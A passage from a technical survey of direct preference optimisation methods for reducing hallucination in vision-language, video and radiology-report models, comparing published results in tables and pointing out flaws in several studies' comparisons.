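| RLHF-V | 1,400 | Muffin 13B | 50.5 → 12.2 | – |
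| Silkie | 80,000 | Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.0 → 25.3 | 53.2 → 55.8 |
| POVID | 17,000 | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 55.7 → 50.7 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 55.7 → 16.0 | 51.6 → 50.4 |

POVID and RLAIF-V used about the same amount of data and the same starting model, yet RLAIF-V was far more effective at reducing mentions of objects that were not in the image. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the responses came from. LLaVA may rarely make the errors that GPT-4V inserts, so lowering their probability changes little. Random word edits failed in translation for the same reason. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because POVID's blurred images are meant to bring out the model's own errors.

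RLAIF-V has a different weakness. Both responses in each comparison come from the same model, so an error the model always makes appears in both, and comparing them does little to train the model to avoid it. According to Yang and colleagues, this is why the method needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

### Learning preferences without looking

Plain DPO on image data often gave disappointing results, which researchers tended to blame on the quality of the preference pairs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, suspected the loss function instead. They trained Bunny 3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without them. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

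A model can apparently learn these preferences largely from the text, for example by learning which answer sounds more plausible. This is another form of the shortcut problem in text-only pairs, and it may make the model rely even less on the image. Wang and colleagues found that after ordinary DPO, Bunny often accepted a false description in the user's question or gave an educated guess. However, ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement for the images to account for, and a test with 96 questions could easily miss a small contribution.

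Their remedy, mDPO, adds a loss that compares the same response under two images. If m is the original image and m′ a damaged version, the new term is

L_image = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c|m,x)/π_ref(y_c|m,x)] − β log[π_θ(y_c|m′,x)/π_ref(y_c|m′,x)] )

Both sides of the comparison use the same chosen response, so the model cannot reduce this loss by favouring one style of answer. It has to make that response more probable with the intact image than with the damaged one, relative to the reference model.

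L_image does not follow from the derivation of DPO, although it resembles the DPO loss. Z depends on both the image and the text, so the β log Z terms no longer cancel when the two images differ, and L_image omits the difference between them. The justification for using L_image is therefore experimental.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the chosen response often became less probable during DPO. They added an anchor:

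L_anchor = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c|m,x)/π_ref(y_c|m,x)] − δ )

With the default δ = 0, the anchor loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the reference model. It serves the same purpose as the likelihood terms that other researchers added for translation and mathematics. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the image term and the anchor.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, CHAIRₛ | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
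|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, DPO with anchor only | 2.36 | 40.3 | – | – |
| Bunny, DPO with image term only | 2.50 | 34.3 | – | – |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

The image term helps more than the anchor, and using both helps more than the sum of their separate effects. On MMHal-Bench, the image term alone adds 0.22 points to the DPO score, the anchor alone adds 0.08, and the two together add 0.68. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise, where its score rose from 1.50 after DPO to 4.17 after mDPO, although that category has only about a dozen questions. Human experts judged mDPO's answers to be as good as DPO's or better in 89% of cases.

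The choice of damaged image also affects the results. Wang and colleagues got the best results with a random crop of less than 20% of the original, which gave the CHAIRₛ of 27.0 in the table. Larger crops gave 33.7, and an unrelated image gave 40.7, probably because it is too easy to tell apart from the original. Training on more pairs improved the mDPO model but not the one trained with ordinary DPO.

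### When a model cannot learn from corrections

Corrections by people or by GPT-4V identify a model's actual mistakes, which should make them excellent training data, but the model may be extremely unlikely to write the corrected text itself. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO has trouble learning from such text because of the KL penalty in the underlying objective. The optimal model only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so a response that is extremely improbable under the reference model stays improbable.

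Suppose the reference model gives a correction a log-probability 40 lower than its own mistaken answer. If the correction has a reward 1 higher and β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the correction's probability relative to the mistaken answer by e¹⁰, but the mistaken answer is still e³⁰ times as probable. The pair's weight in the gradient can also become small long before the model would produce the correction.

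Yang and colleagues go further and say that a model can "never" learn a preferred response whose initial probability is near zero. This is too strong for DPO in practice, because a language model gives every response some probability and the loss sets no hard limit on the divergence. Zephyr also improved greatly by training on responses that other models had written. Still, Yang and colleagues observed the effect in their experiments, where ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens in 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised.

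Their method, OPA-DPO, makes the model more likely to produce the corrected answers before DPO begins. The model first answers 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V then marks each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these revisions and on the dataset's own preferred answers. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, and the original answers serve as the rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended much the same fine-tuning step in 2023 for datasets whose answers came from another model.

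The DPO stage compares the original answer with the revision and with the dataset's preferred answer, and gives more weight to sentences that contained errors. It also includes an anchor and an image term, which uses a damaged image with 30% of its pixels masked. The next table shows the effect of each stage separately.

| Training | 7B: AMBER hallucination rate | 7B: AMBER coverage | 13B: AMBER hallucination rate | 13B: AMBER coverage |
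|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning alone did about as well as the DPO stage alone at 7B and clearly better at 13B. Using both stages roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with either alone. Fine-tuning also increased coverage; the loss of coverage came from the DPO stage. The final models were also more cautious on POPE. At 7B, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often.

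The image term and the anchor also reduced endless repetition in these experiments. With the full loss, 0.6% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions ended this way, compared with 15.7% without the image term and 6.7% without the anchor.

### Difficulty weighting

Four methods from 2026 change how much individual pairs, words or parts of an image count in training. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, start from the observation that DPO quickly fits pairs with an obvious difference and learns less from subtle ones. They estimate how easy each pair is in two ways. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA 1.5 measures how much more probable it is. After scaling both gaps to between 0 and 1, they average them, giving more weight to the model that ranks the training pairs more accurately. They then add 1, which gives a factor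 b between 1 and 2, and train with

L = −log σ(b · margin)

Easy pairs have a high b, which gives them more weight early in training and less weight later, although Qiu and colleagues describe it simply as giving them less weight. The strength of the update is proportional to b · σ(−b · margin). At the start, when the margin is 0, the update for a pair with b = 2 is twice as strong as for a pair with b = 1. The two are equal at a margin of 0.88, and at a margin of 2 the easy pair's update is only about a third as strong. The method therefore lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then focus on harder ones.

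The DA-DPO experiments used 180,000 preference pairs whose rejected responses contained injected errors or came from prompts that weakened the role of the image. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reduced LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate on AMBER only from 36.4% to 35.7%, while DA-DPO, which weights pairs by difficulty, reduced it to 28.0%. For the 13B model, ordinary DPO raised the rate from 33.9% to 45.7%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 32.2%. Much of the benefit of difficulty weighting came from preventing harm that ordinary DPO caused. On GQA, a test of general visual reasoning, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% after ordinary DPO but only to 59.8% after DA-DPO.

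The 7B comparison is not fully controlled, because Qiu and colleagues took the ordinary DPO model from an earlier project instead of training it themselves. When they ran ordinary DPO on each quarter of the same data, sorted by LLaVA's estimate of difficulty, all four models had lower hallucination rates (30.5% to 35.4%) than the one trained on the full set. Some of DA-DPO's lead may therefore come from different training settings. Simply removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs did not consistently improve results.

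### Uncertainty-aware exploratory DPO

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on words that a model should have taken from the image but guessed from the text. To find them, they blur the image and note which token the model now considers most likely. They then return to the clear image and calculate

u = score of the token predicted from the blurred image − score of the actual token

where both scores are the model's raw outputs with the clear image. A high u means that the model still favours its text-based guess over the word in the response, even though it can see the image.

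In the chosen response, the method gives more weight to tokens that have a high u and whose scores hardly depend on the image. In one example, these include "other people", which refers to small figures in the background. In the rejected response, it reduces the penalty on tokens that depend on the image, so that training does not erase correct visual knowledge. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, the weights range from about 0.7 to 1.3.

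The comparison with ordinary DPO also shows how much the training data matter.

| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Pairs | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, RLHF-V data | 5,700 | 2.26 | 22.9 |
| New method, RLHF-V data | 5,700 | 2.82 | 17.4 |
| DPO, RLAIF-V data | 16,000 | 2.73 | 13.4 |
| New method, RLAIF-V data | 16,000 | 2.95 | 12.5 |

On an enlarged RLHF-V dataset, the new loss reduced the hallucination rate by 5.5 points. Switching to the RLAIF-V data while keeping ordinary DPO reduced it by 9.5 points, and adding the new loss then reduced it by only 0.9 more. The RLAIF-V dataset is larger, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, ordinary DPO can work well on images if the preference pairs are good, which weakens the argument that its loss is at fault.

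On the newer Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ordinary DPO cut the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.6%, and the new method cut it to 14.7%. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with ordinary DPO and to 85.1% with the new method. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's slightly lower accuracy with the RLHF-V data to greater caution, since the models answer "yes" less often. Their main results do not include coverage, so it is unclear whether the models also left out more detail.

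### Oriented pickup preference optimisation

Zou and colleagues use three versions of each image: the original, a noisy copy, and a copy that enlarges the regions most relevant to the question, which are identified from the model's own attention. Two image terms like the one in mDPO train the model to favour the correct answer more strongly with the third version than with the original, and more strongly with the original than with the noisy copy. Other terms give extra weight to the words where the two responses differ most and limit how far the model drifts from the reference model.

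The training set had 8,000 examples, some of which involve reading text in images. The AMBER hallucination rates below include the paper's results for ordinary DPO and mDPO.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | mDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 40.4 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.1 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The advantage is large for LLaVA 1.5 but small for the stronger Qwen model, where the difference from ordinary DPO is about 13 of the 1,004 descriptions. Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated all the preference-training baselines in the same pipeline. However, the mDPO figures for LLaVA 1.5 on AMBER and Object HalBench are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for a model trained on VLFeedback. If both sets of figures come from the same model, the comparison on LLaVA 1.5 reflects a difference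 in training data as well as in loss.

The method helps even when it enlarges the wrong region, though less. With LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRₛ fell from 11.3% to 4.3% when the researchers enlarged the relevant parts of the image, and to 7.5% when they deliberately enlarged the wrong ones. However, all the preference methods reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a difficult test of reading text in images. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% with ordinary DPO and to 31.6% with the new method. Zou and colleagues attribute this partly to the test's long and complicated prompts. For reading documents, this loss would outweigh a small reduction in false objects.

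### PEA-DPO

*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the most important part of the image instead of a random part. It makes 30 versions of each image, each with a random 9% covered, and uses CLIP to choose the one that differs most in meaning from the original. This version becomes the damaged image in a loss similar to mDPO's.

The version they tested departs further from DPO. It has no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and replaces the logistic function with a fixed target. For two responses to the same image, the loss is

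max(0, 1.5 − [log π_θ(y_c|m,x)/|y_c| − log π_θ(y_r|m,x)/|y_r|])

The loss is zero once the difference reaches 1.5, so the pair has no further effect, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The image term works the same way with a target of 4.5.

On Object HalBench, the trained 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA 1.5 both mentioned a false object in 4.3% of descriptions. At 7B, the AMBER hallucination rate was 10.3% when CLIP was used to choose the masked area, compared with 11.3% for random crops and 12.3% for a completely black image. The main results include no ordinary DPO model trained on the same data, so they do not show how much the new loss improves on ordinary DPO. The RLAIF-V pairs that Feng and colleagues used already work well with the ordinary DPO loss.

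### Comparing gains across studies

The table below brings together AMBER results for LLaVA 1.5 7B, before and after training. Each row uses the baseline from its own study.

| Method | Source of pairs | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Wang and colleagues) | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 34.7 → 34.5 | 51.8 → 55.1 |
| mDPO | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 34.7 → 24.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Own responses, 16,000 | 34.7 → 16.2 | 51.6 → 50.4 |
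| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrections, 4,800 | 34.7 → 11.6 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| DA-DPO | Mostly artificial errors, 180,000 | 36.4 → 28.0 | 51.0 → 57.4 |
| Uncertainty-aware DPO | RLAIF-V, 16,000 | 34.7 → 12.5 | – |
| Oriented pickup | RLAIF-V and TextVQA, 8,000 | 40.4 → 14.9 | 50.1 → 59.3 |
| PEA-DPO | RLAIF-V, 22,000 | 36.4 → 10.3 | 51.0 → 46.7 |

These rows do not give a reliable ranking of the losses, because the training data differ in almost every case and even the starting rate for the same model ranges from 34.7% to 40.4%. Starting rates vary more on Object HalBench, where LLaVA 1.5 7B has a CHAIRᵢ of about 16% in some studies and 25% or more in others. Feng and colleagues report that PEA-DPO reduced CHAIRᵢ by 87%, from 25.2% to 3.2%. Measured from the lower baseline of 15.9%, the same final rate would be an 80% reduction.

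Some published tables also mix up the starting models. Both *mDPO* and *PEA-DPO* list RLHF-V under LLaVA 1.5 13B, with the same Object HalBench scores of 12.2% and 7.5% that Yu and colleagues reported for their model based on Muffin. Readers could easily mistake these scores for an improvement to LLaVA. The safest comparisons are within a single study that keeps the model, data and evaluation fixed, such as the comparison of DPO with mDPO by Wang and colleagues and the tests on two datasets by Zhang and colleagues.

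### Lost detail

Coverage fell by about four percentage points in the two models with the lowest hallucination rates in the table, OPA-DPO and PEA-DPO. For an image with 25 annotated objects, that means the description mentions one fewer. Yang et al. and Feng et al. both describe their models as slightly conservative. Bunny's coverage fell further under mDPO, by eight points.

Preference training can reduce hallucination without making descriptions less detailed. Oriented pickup preference optimisation raised LLaVA 1.5's coverage by nine points while cutting its hallucination rate by more than half, but LLaVA-NeXT's coverage fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. DA-DPO likewise raised coverage in both LLaVA 1.5 models but lowered it from 74.8% to 64.1% in LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model whose coverage was much higher before training. Models that already give detailed descriptions may be more prone to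 losing detail.

Whether fewer false statements are worth a loss of detail depends on the use. Leaving a chair out of a caption hardly matters, but leaving a finding out of a radiology report might. To check that PEA-DPO's low error rate did not come simply from saying less, Feng and colleagues also measured recall, the share of objects in the image that a description mentions. On Object HalBench, PEA-DPO's recall was 52.3%, well above the 43.3% of OPA-DPO, which also had a higher error rate. DAMA, another preference method, had slightly higher recall at 54.5%, but its rate of descriptions with a false object was more than twice PEA-DPO's. The comparison omits the original LLaVA model, so it does not show how much detail training removed.

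## Visual reasoning, video and medical images

Many visual tasks require more than describing an image correctly. A model may have to calculate with the numbers in a chart, find the right moment in a long video or write a report on an X-ray. Researchers have applied DPO to such tasks, often by withholding some of the evidence from the model and using its answer as the rejected response.

### Mixed Preference Optimisation

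Reasoning step by step usually helps language models with mathematics, but in 2024 it made many open vision-language models worse. InternVL2 8B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 58.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, when it answered directly, and 56.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop to SFT, which trains a model to continue correct text, whereas in a long solution the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

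Their remedy, Mixed Preference Optimisation (MPO), trains the model on pairs of responses with a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.8 · L_preference + 0.2 · L_quality + L_generation

If r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the three losses are

L_preference = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

L_quality = −log σ(r_c − δ) − log σ(δ − r_r)

L_generation = −log π_θ(y_c|x) / |y_c|

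The preference loss is ordinary DPO. The quality loss comes from a method called BCO and treats each response separately. This loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises above δ, a running average of earlier rewards, and as the rejected response's reward drops below δ. The generation loss is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added for text-only mathematics.

The quality loss only partly prevents the chosen response from becoming less probable, because δ also falls if all the rewards fall. The generation loss directly counteracts the drop in the chosen response's probability.

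### Pairs with and without a known answer

The training set, MMPR, has about 3 million pairs, 2.5 million of which are for questions with known answers. For these, the researchers sampled up to 32 solutions per question and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. They counted a solution without a clear final answer as wrong, which may explain why the model also got better at following exact instructions. They left out general questions about photographs, because a correct full sentence could be marked wrong against a one-word answer key.

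The other 750,000 pairs come from questions whose answers a program cannot easily check. The model first answers with the image. The researchers then cut this answer in half and have the model finish it without the image. The original answer becomes the chosen response, and the version finished without the image becomes the rejected one. Since the same model writes both endings, the main difference between them should be what the image contributed. The chosen response may still contain errors, but it should contain fewer than the rejected one.

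This shortcut worked almost as well as RLAIF-V's method of checking each claim. With the same prompts and chosen responses, RLAIF-V's rejected responses lowered the share of InternVL2 8B's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 18.4% to 7.3%, and endings written without the image lowered it to 7.6%. The shortcut took 571 tokens to generate each pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V. The results also depended on where the answer was cut. Keeping only the first quarter gave a share of 9.3%, probably because the rejected response became too obviously bad, and keeping three quarters gave 11.6%.

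### Which losses matter

MPO raised the 8B model's MathVista score with reasoning from 56.8 to 67.0, close to the 76B model's 67.5 before MPO. It also raised the 76B model's score to 70.9. However, SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the 8B model's score to 64.2, a gain of 7.4 points compared with MPO's 10.2.

The contrast between responses helped more on M3CoT, a set of questions from several disciplines that require reasoning about images. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared losses by training on pairs from M3CoT's training questions. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

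| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Preference loss (DPO) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Quality loss (BCO) | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Preference and quality | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Preference and generation | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Ordinary DPO greatly improved accuracy, but the model still did better without reasoning. Adding either the quality loss or the generation loss fixed this, and adding both brought almost no further gain. On the full MMPR dataset, DPO plus the generation loss scored 66.4 on MathVista, 0.6 points below MPO. Dropping the quality loss would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

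The generation loss also made the output more reliable. After ordinary DPO, 16.4% of the model's responses were so garbled or repetitive that a program could not extract an answer. Adding the generation loss reduced this to 0.4%, and using all three losses reduced it to 0.3%.

### InternVL3.5

Later InternVL models use MPO as a short stage before online reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained InternVL3.5 on about 200,000 stored pairs. They then used Group Sequence Policy Optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that compares the probability of a whole response, rather than of each token, before and after an update. For this online stage, they kept questions that the model had answered correctly in 20% to 80% of the stored responses and added newer datasets, for a total of about 70,000 questions.

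The table shows the 8B model's results. The average covers seven tests of visual reasoning and mathematics, and a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | Average | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 | 74.2 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 | 75.9 |
| GSPO, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 | 77.9 |
| GSPO, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 | 78.1 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 | 78.4 |

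MPO achieved almost three quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO in about a twentieth of the time. MPO's 300 hours probably exclude sampling the stored responses, which several models can share. Running both MPO and GSPO scored 2.1 points higher than two passes of GSPO and took about half as long. The two approaches scored almost the same on MathVista, and most of the lead came from other tests.

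One pass of GSPO added 4.0 points after MPO and 3.7 points without it, so the offline stage did not reduce the gain from online training. As in Olmo 3, the model that went through both stages had the higher final score.

The pattern held for all eight model sizes, from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. MPO raised the average by 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO then added 2.9 to 9.6. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not report a run that replaced MPO with SFT on the chosen responses. Since SFT had produced most of the MathVista gain in the 2024 experiments, it is unclear how much of the offline gain depends on preference pairs. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes another reasoning model that goes through MPO before reinforcement learning, with a reward model supplying the preferences.

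### Judging video answers from captions

Preference labels for video are expensive because a judge has to look at many frames. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, used captions instead. GPT-4V described 900,000 videos, each from ten evenly spaced frames. ChatGPT turned some of these captions into questions and reference answers, and a 7B video model answered 20,000 of the questions six times each.

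ChatGPT then scored every answer from 1 to 5 using the question, the reference answer and the caption. The researchers paired answers that scored at least 3 with answers that scored lower, which gave about 17,000 pairs. They put the cost of this labelling at under $20, compared with $3,000 for 10,000 human-labelled examples in an earlier project. The $20 does not appear to include the cost of the captions.

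After DPO on these pairs, the model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, averaged 70.8% on three sets of short questions about videos, up from 62.7% after SFT. ChatGPT also marked these tests, and an older version of it gave the same DPO model 82.0%. The gain from DPO varied less, from 7.2 to 9.9 points across the three versions tried.

The method's weakness is that ChatGPT never receives the video. In a one-minute clip, ten frames are about six seconds apart, so a brief action may fall between them, and frames contain no sound. If an answer includes a true detail that the caption omits, ChatGPT may mark it as a hallucination. If the caption is wrong, ChatGPT may reward an answer that repeats the mistake. Writing the questions from the captions reduces the problem, because the questions then concern things the captions cover, but the training also leaves out whatever the captions miss.

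To test ChatGPT as a judge, Zhang, Gui and colleagues had GPT-4V score two answers for each of 490 videos from the frames. Excluding ties, the two models scored the same answer higher just over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.47. GPT-4V had also written the captions, so this test could easily miss errors it made in both the captions and the scores. Human ratings would have been a stronger check.

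### Pairs built around timing

*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates worse answers by hiding the relevant part of a video. The method selects a segment, captions its frames and has GPT-4o mini write questions about it. The model being trained produces the chosen response using the frames from that segment, and the rejected response using only some of those frames or only frames from elsewhere in the video. GPT-4o mini then reads the captions and removes pairs in which the chosen answer looks wrong or the rejected one looks better. During DPO, the prompt contains the video rather than the selected frames, so the model has to learn to find the relevant part itself.

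The researchers trained LongVA 7B on 10,000 such pairs, with an added SFT term, in about four hours on eight GPUs. They also built pairs from the same videos using the caption-judging method of Zhang, Gui and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on three video benchmarks.

| LongVA 7B | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
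| DPO, caption-judged pairs | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| New pairs, unfiltered | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| New pairs, filtered | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

The gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points are modest but consistent, and about half of them depend on the filter. An equal mix of incomplete and irrelevant frames worked better than either kind alone. LongVA got worse when its input grew from 64 to 128 frames, whereas the trained model kept improving, which suggests that it became better at ignoring irrelevant material. A model mainly learns where to look from these pairs, and learns less about the order of events, because the rejected answer usually comes from missing frames rather than a mistaken sequence.

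*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the order of events more directly, but it needs manual annotation. Its 7,200 question-and-answer examples, drawn from 3,878 videos, include the times of events and the positions of objects. Each example has two rejected answers, one that relates to the video but gets something wrong, such as the action or the sequence, and one that is unrelated to the video. The loss also contains several terms like the image term in mDPO. One of them trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability when it is shown the clip containing the event than when it is shown a clip without it.

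The method was tested on VideoHallucer, which pairs a basic question about something in the video with a question about an invented detail. The overall score is meant to count the pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly.

| Video-LLaVA 7B | Basic | Invented detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary DPO, new data | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
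| VistaDPO without the clip term | 97.8 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

The original model accepted most invented details. VistaDPO corrected many of these errors, and the model's score on basic questions also rose, so the training did not make it reject true statements. Ordinary DPO on the new data produced more than two thirds of the gain on invented details, and the clip term added only 2.1 points. The careful annotation therefore seems to matter more than the timing loss.

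The overall score of 54.3 cannot be correct if it is the percentage of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that answers 98.2% of basic questions and 64.4% of the others correctly must get both right in at least 62.6% of pairs. The Hound-DPO row does not isolate the effect of the loss, because its scores on ordinary video questions are identical to those of LLaVA-Hound-DPO, which had extra caption training and SFT before DPO.

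To test timing further, Huang and colleagues played the videos backwards and changed the correct answers to match. The original model and Hound-DPO did much worse on questions about when events happened, in what order and for how long, while VistaDPO did only slightly worse. This is better evidence that VistaDPO uses the order of frames, because a model that relies on the usual course of events would fail.

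*AVC-DPO* (2025) uses 1,280 preference pairs about time and 711 about space to improve detailed video captions.

### Radiology reports that mention earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged since the prior exam". A model trained on these reports learns to write such phrases even when it receives only one image. These invented comparisons can mislead a doctor and displace useful information. For example, a report may describe the heart size as unchanged instead of stating whether the heart is enlarged.

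Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO to reduce made-up references to earlier exams. They took 20,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays with reports, selecting ones that probably mentioned an earlier exam. GPT-4 edited each report line by line, leaving most lines unchanged. It rewrote lines that were partly about an earlier exam ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and deleted those that meant nothing without one. The edited report became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one, which gave 19,806 usable pairs.

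Most lines in a pair of reports are identical, and Banerjee and colleagues worried that ordinary DPO would penalise correct lines because they appear in the rejected report. They therefore also tried halving the weight of the unchanged lines or ignoring them, much as RLHF-V gives corrected segments more weight. However, the same lines also appear in the chosen report, so the two effects should largely cancel.

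DPO reduced the number of lines that mentioned earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, or 69% to 79%, while scores on automatic measures of clinical accuracy held steady. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams from the training reports, so the model apparently went further than its examples, as in the experiment with bold headings.

A radiologist or trainee radiologist also did a blinded review, counting references to earlier exams and looking for errors likely to affect a patient's treatment. The review covered 33 imaging studies, which is enough to confirm a large change in wording but not to establish safety. Even if a model made no serious errors in 33 reports, its true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 9%.

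### Pairs from existing reports

*CheXalign* (2024) aims to improve the overall quality of X-ray reports without asking radiologists for new feedback. Public datasets already contain a radiologist's report for each X-ray, so an automatic metric can rank a model's reports by comparing them with that reference. The paper uses two such metrics. GREEN uses a language model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors, while BERTScore measures general similarity in meaning.

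The table shows GREEN scores for CheXagent, an open model for chest X-rays, with and without a correction for length.

| Training | MIMIC-CXR | Length-controlled | CheXpert Plus | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 0.249 | 0.218 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| DPO, ranked by BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.208 |
| DPO, ranked by GREEN | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| Length-controlled DPO, ranked by GREEN | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.268 |

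When GREEN both ranks the pairs and scores the result, the model may simply learn to exploit the metric, as in translation. The BERTScore row shows that pairs chosen by a different metric still raised the GREEN score on MIMIC-CXR, by about half as much, so part of the improvement is probably real.

Report length explains another part of the gain. On CheXpert Plus, ordinary DPO with GREEN raised the score by 30%, but by only 10% after correcting for length. A version of DPO that controls for length during training gained about 32% with or without the correction, which is a good reason to prefer it. Even the best scores in the table are low, however. A GREEN score of 0.33 corresponds to roughly two significant errors for every matching finding.

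Metrics that compare whole reports have another weakness, because two radiologists can describe the same finding in very different words. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) argues that plain DPO therefore fails to separate clinical differences from differences in phrasing. It makes the same criticism of several earlier methods, including MMedPO, which weights pairs by clinical relevance. It adds that these methods work mainly on the text and do little to connect each statement with the image. GPT-4's line-by-line edits largely avoid the phrasing problem, but they suit only errors that someone can identify without looking at the X-ray.

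Changing the loss has not stopped models from misreading images either. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested nine versions of DPO on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and found that existing DPO models still often misinterpreted images. It proposes a new set of preference pairs aimed at those errors.

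## Generating speech and images

The models in the last two sections take images or video as input but answer in text. Other language models generate speech or images by predicting tokens that represent short stretches of sound or small patches of a picture. Developers can train them with the ordinary DPO loss. Determining which of two outputs is better is again harder. A program can check whether speech contains the right words, but it cannot easily judge whether the speech sounds natural or whether a picture is attractive.

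### Sound and pictures as tokens

Developers first train a tokeniser, a separate model that compresses a recording or picture into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list called a codebook. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound or pixels. As *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) explains, this makes speech synthesis a language-modelling task. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), one token covers 80 milliseconds of speech, so ten seconds take 125 tokens. Pictures need many more tokens. *Emu3* (2024), a report on a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a tokeniser that turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 entries.

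The log-probability of a recording or picture is a sum over its tokens, as for text, and the derivation of DPO does not depend on what the tokens represent. Sequence length matters in practice, because small changes in the tokens' log-probabilities add up. If training makes each of 4,096 image tokens 0.1% more probable, the whole image becomes about 60 times as probable.

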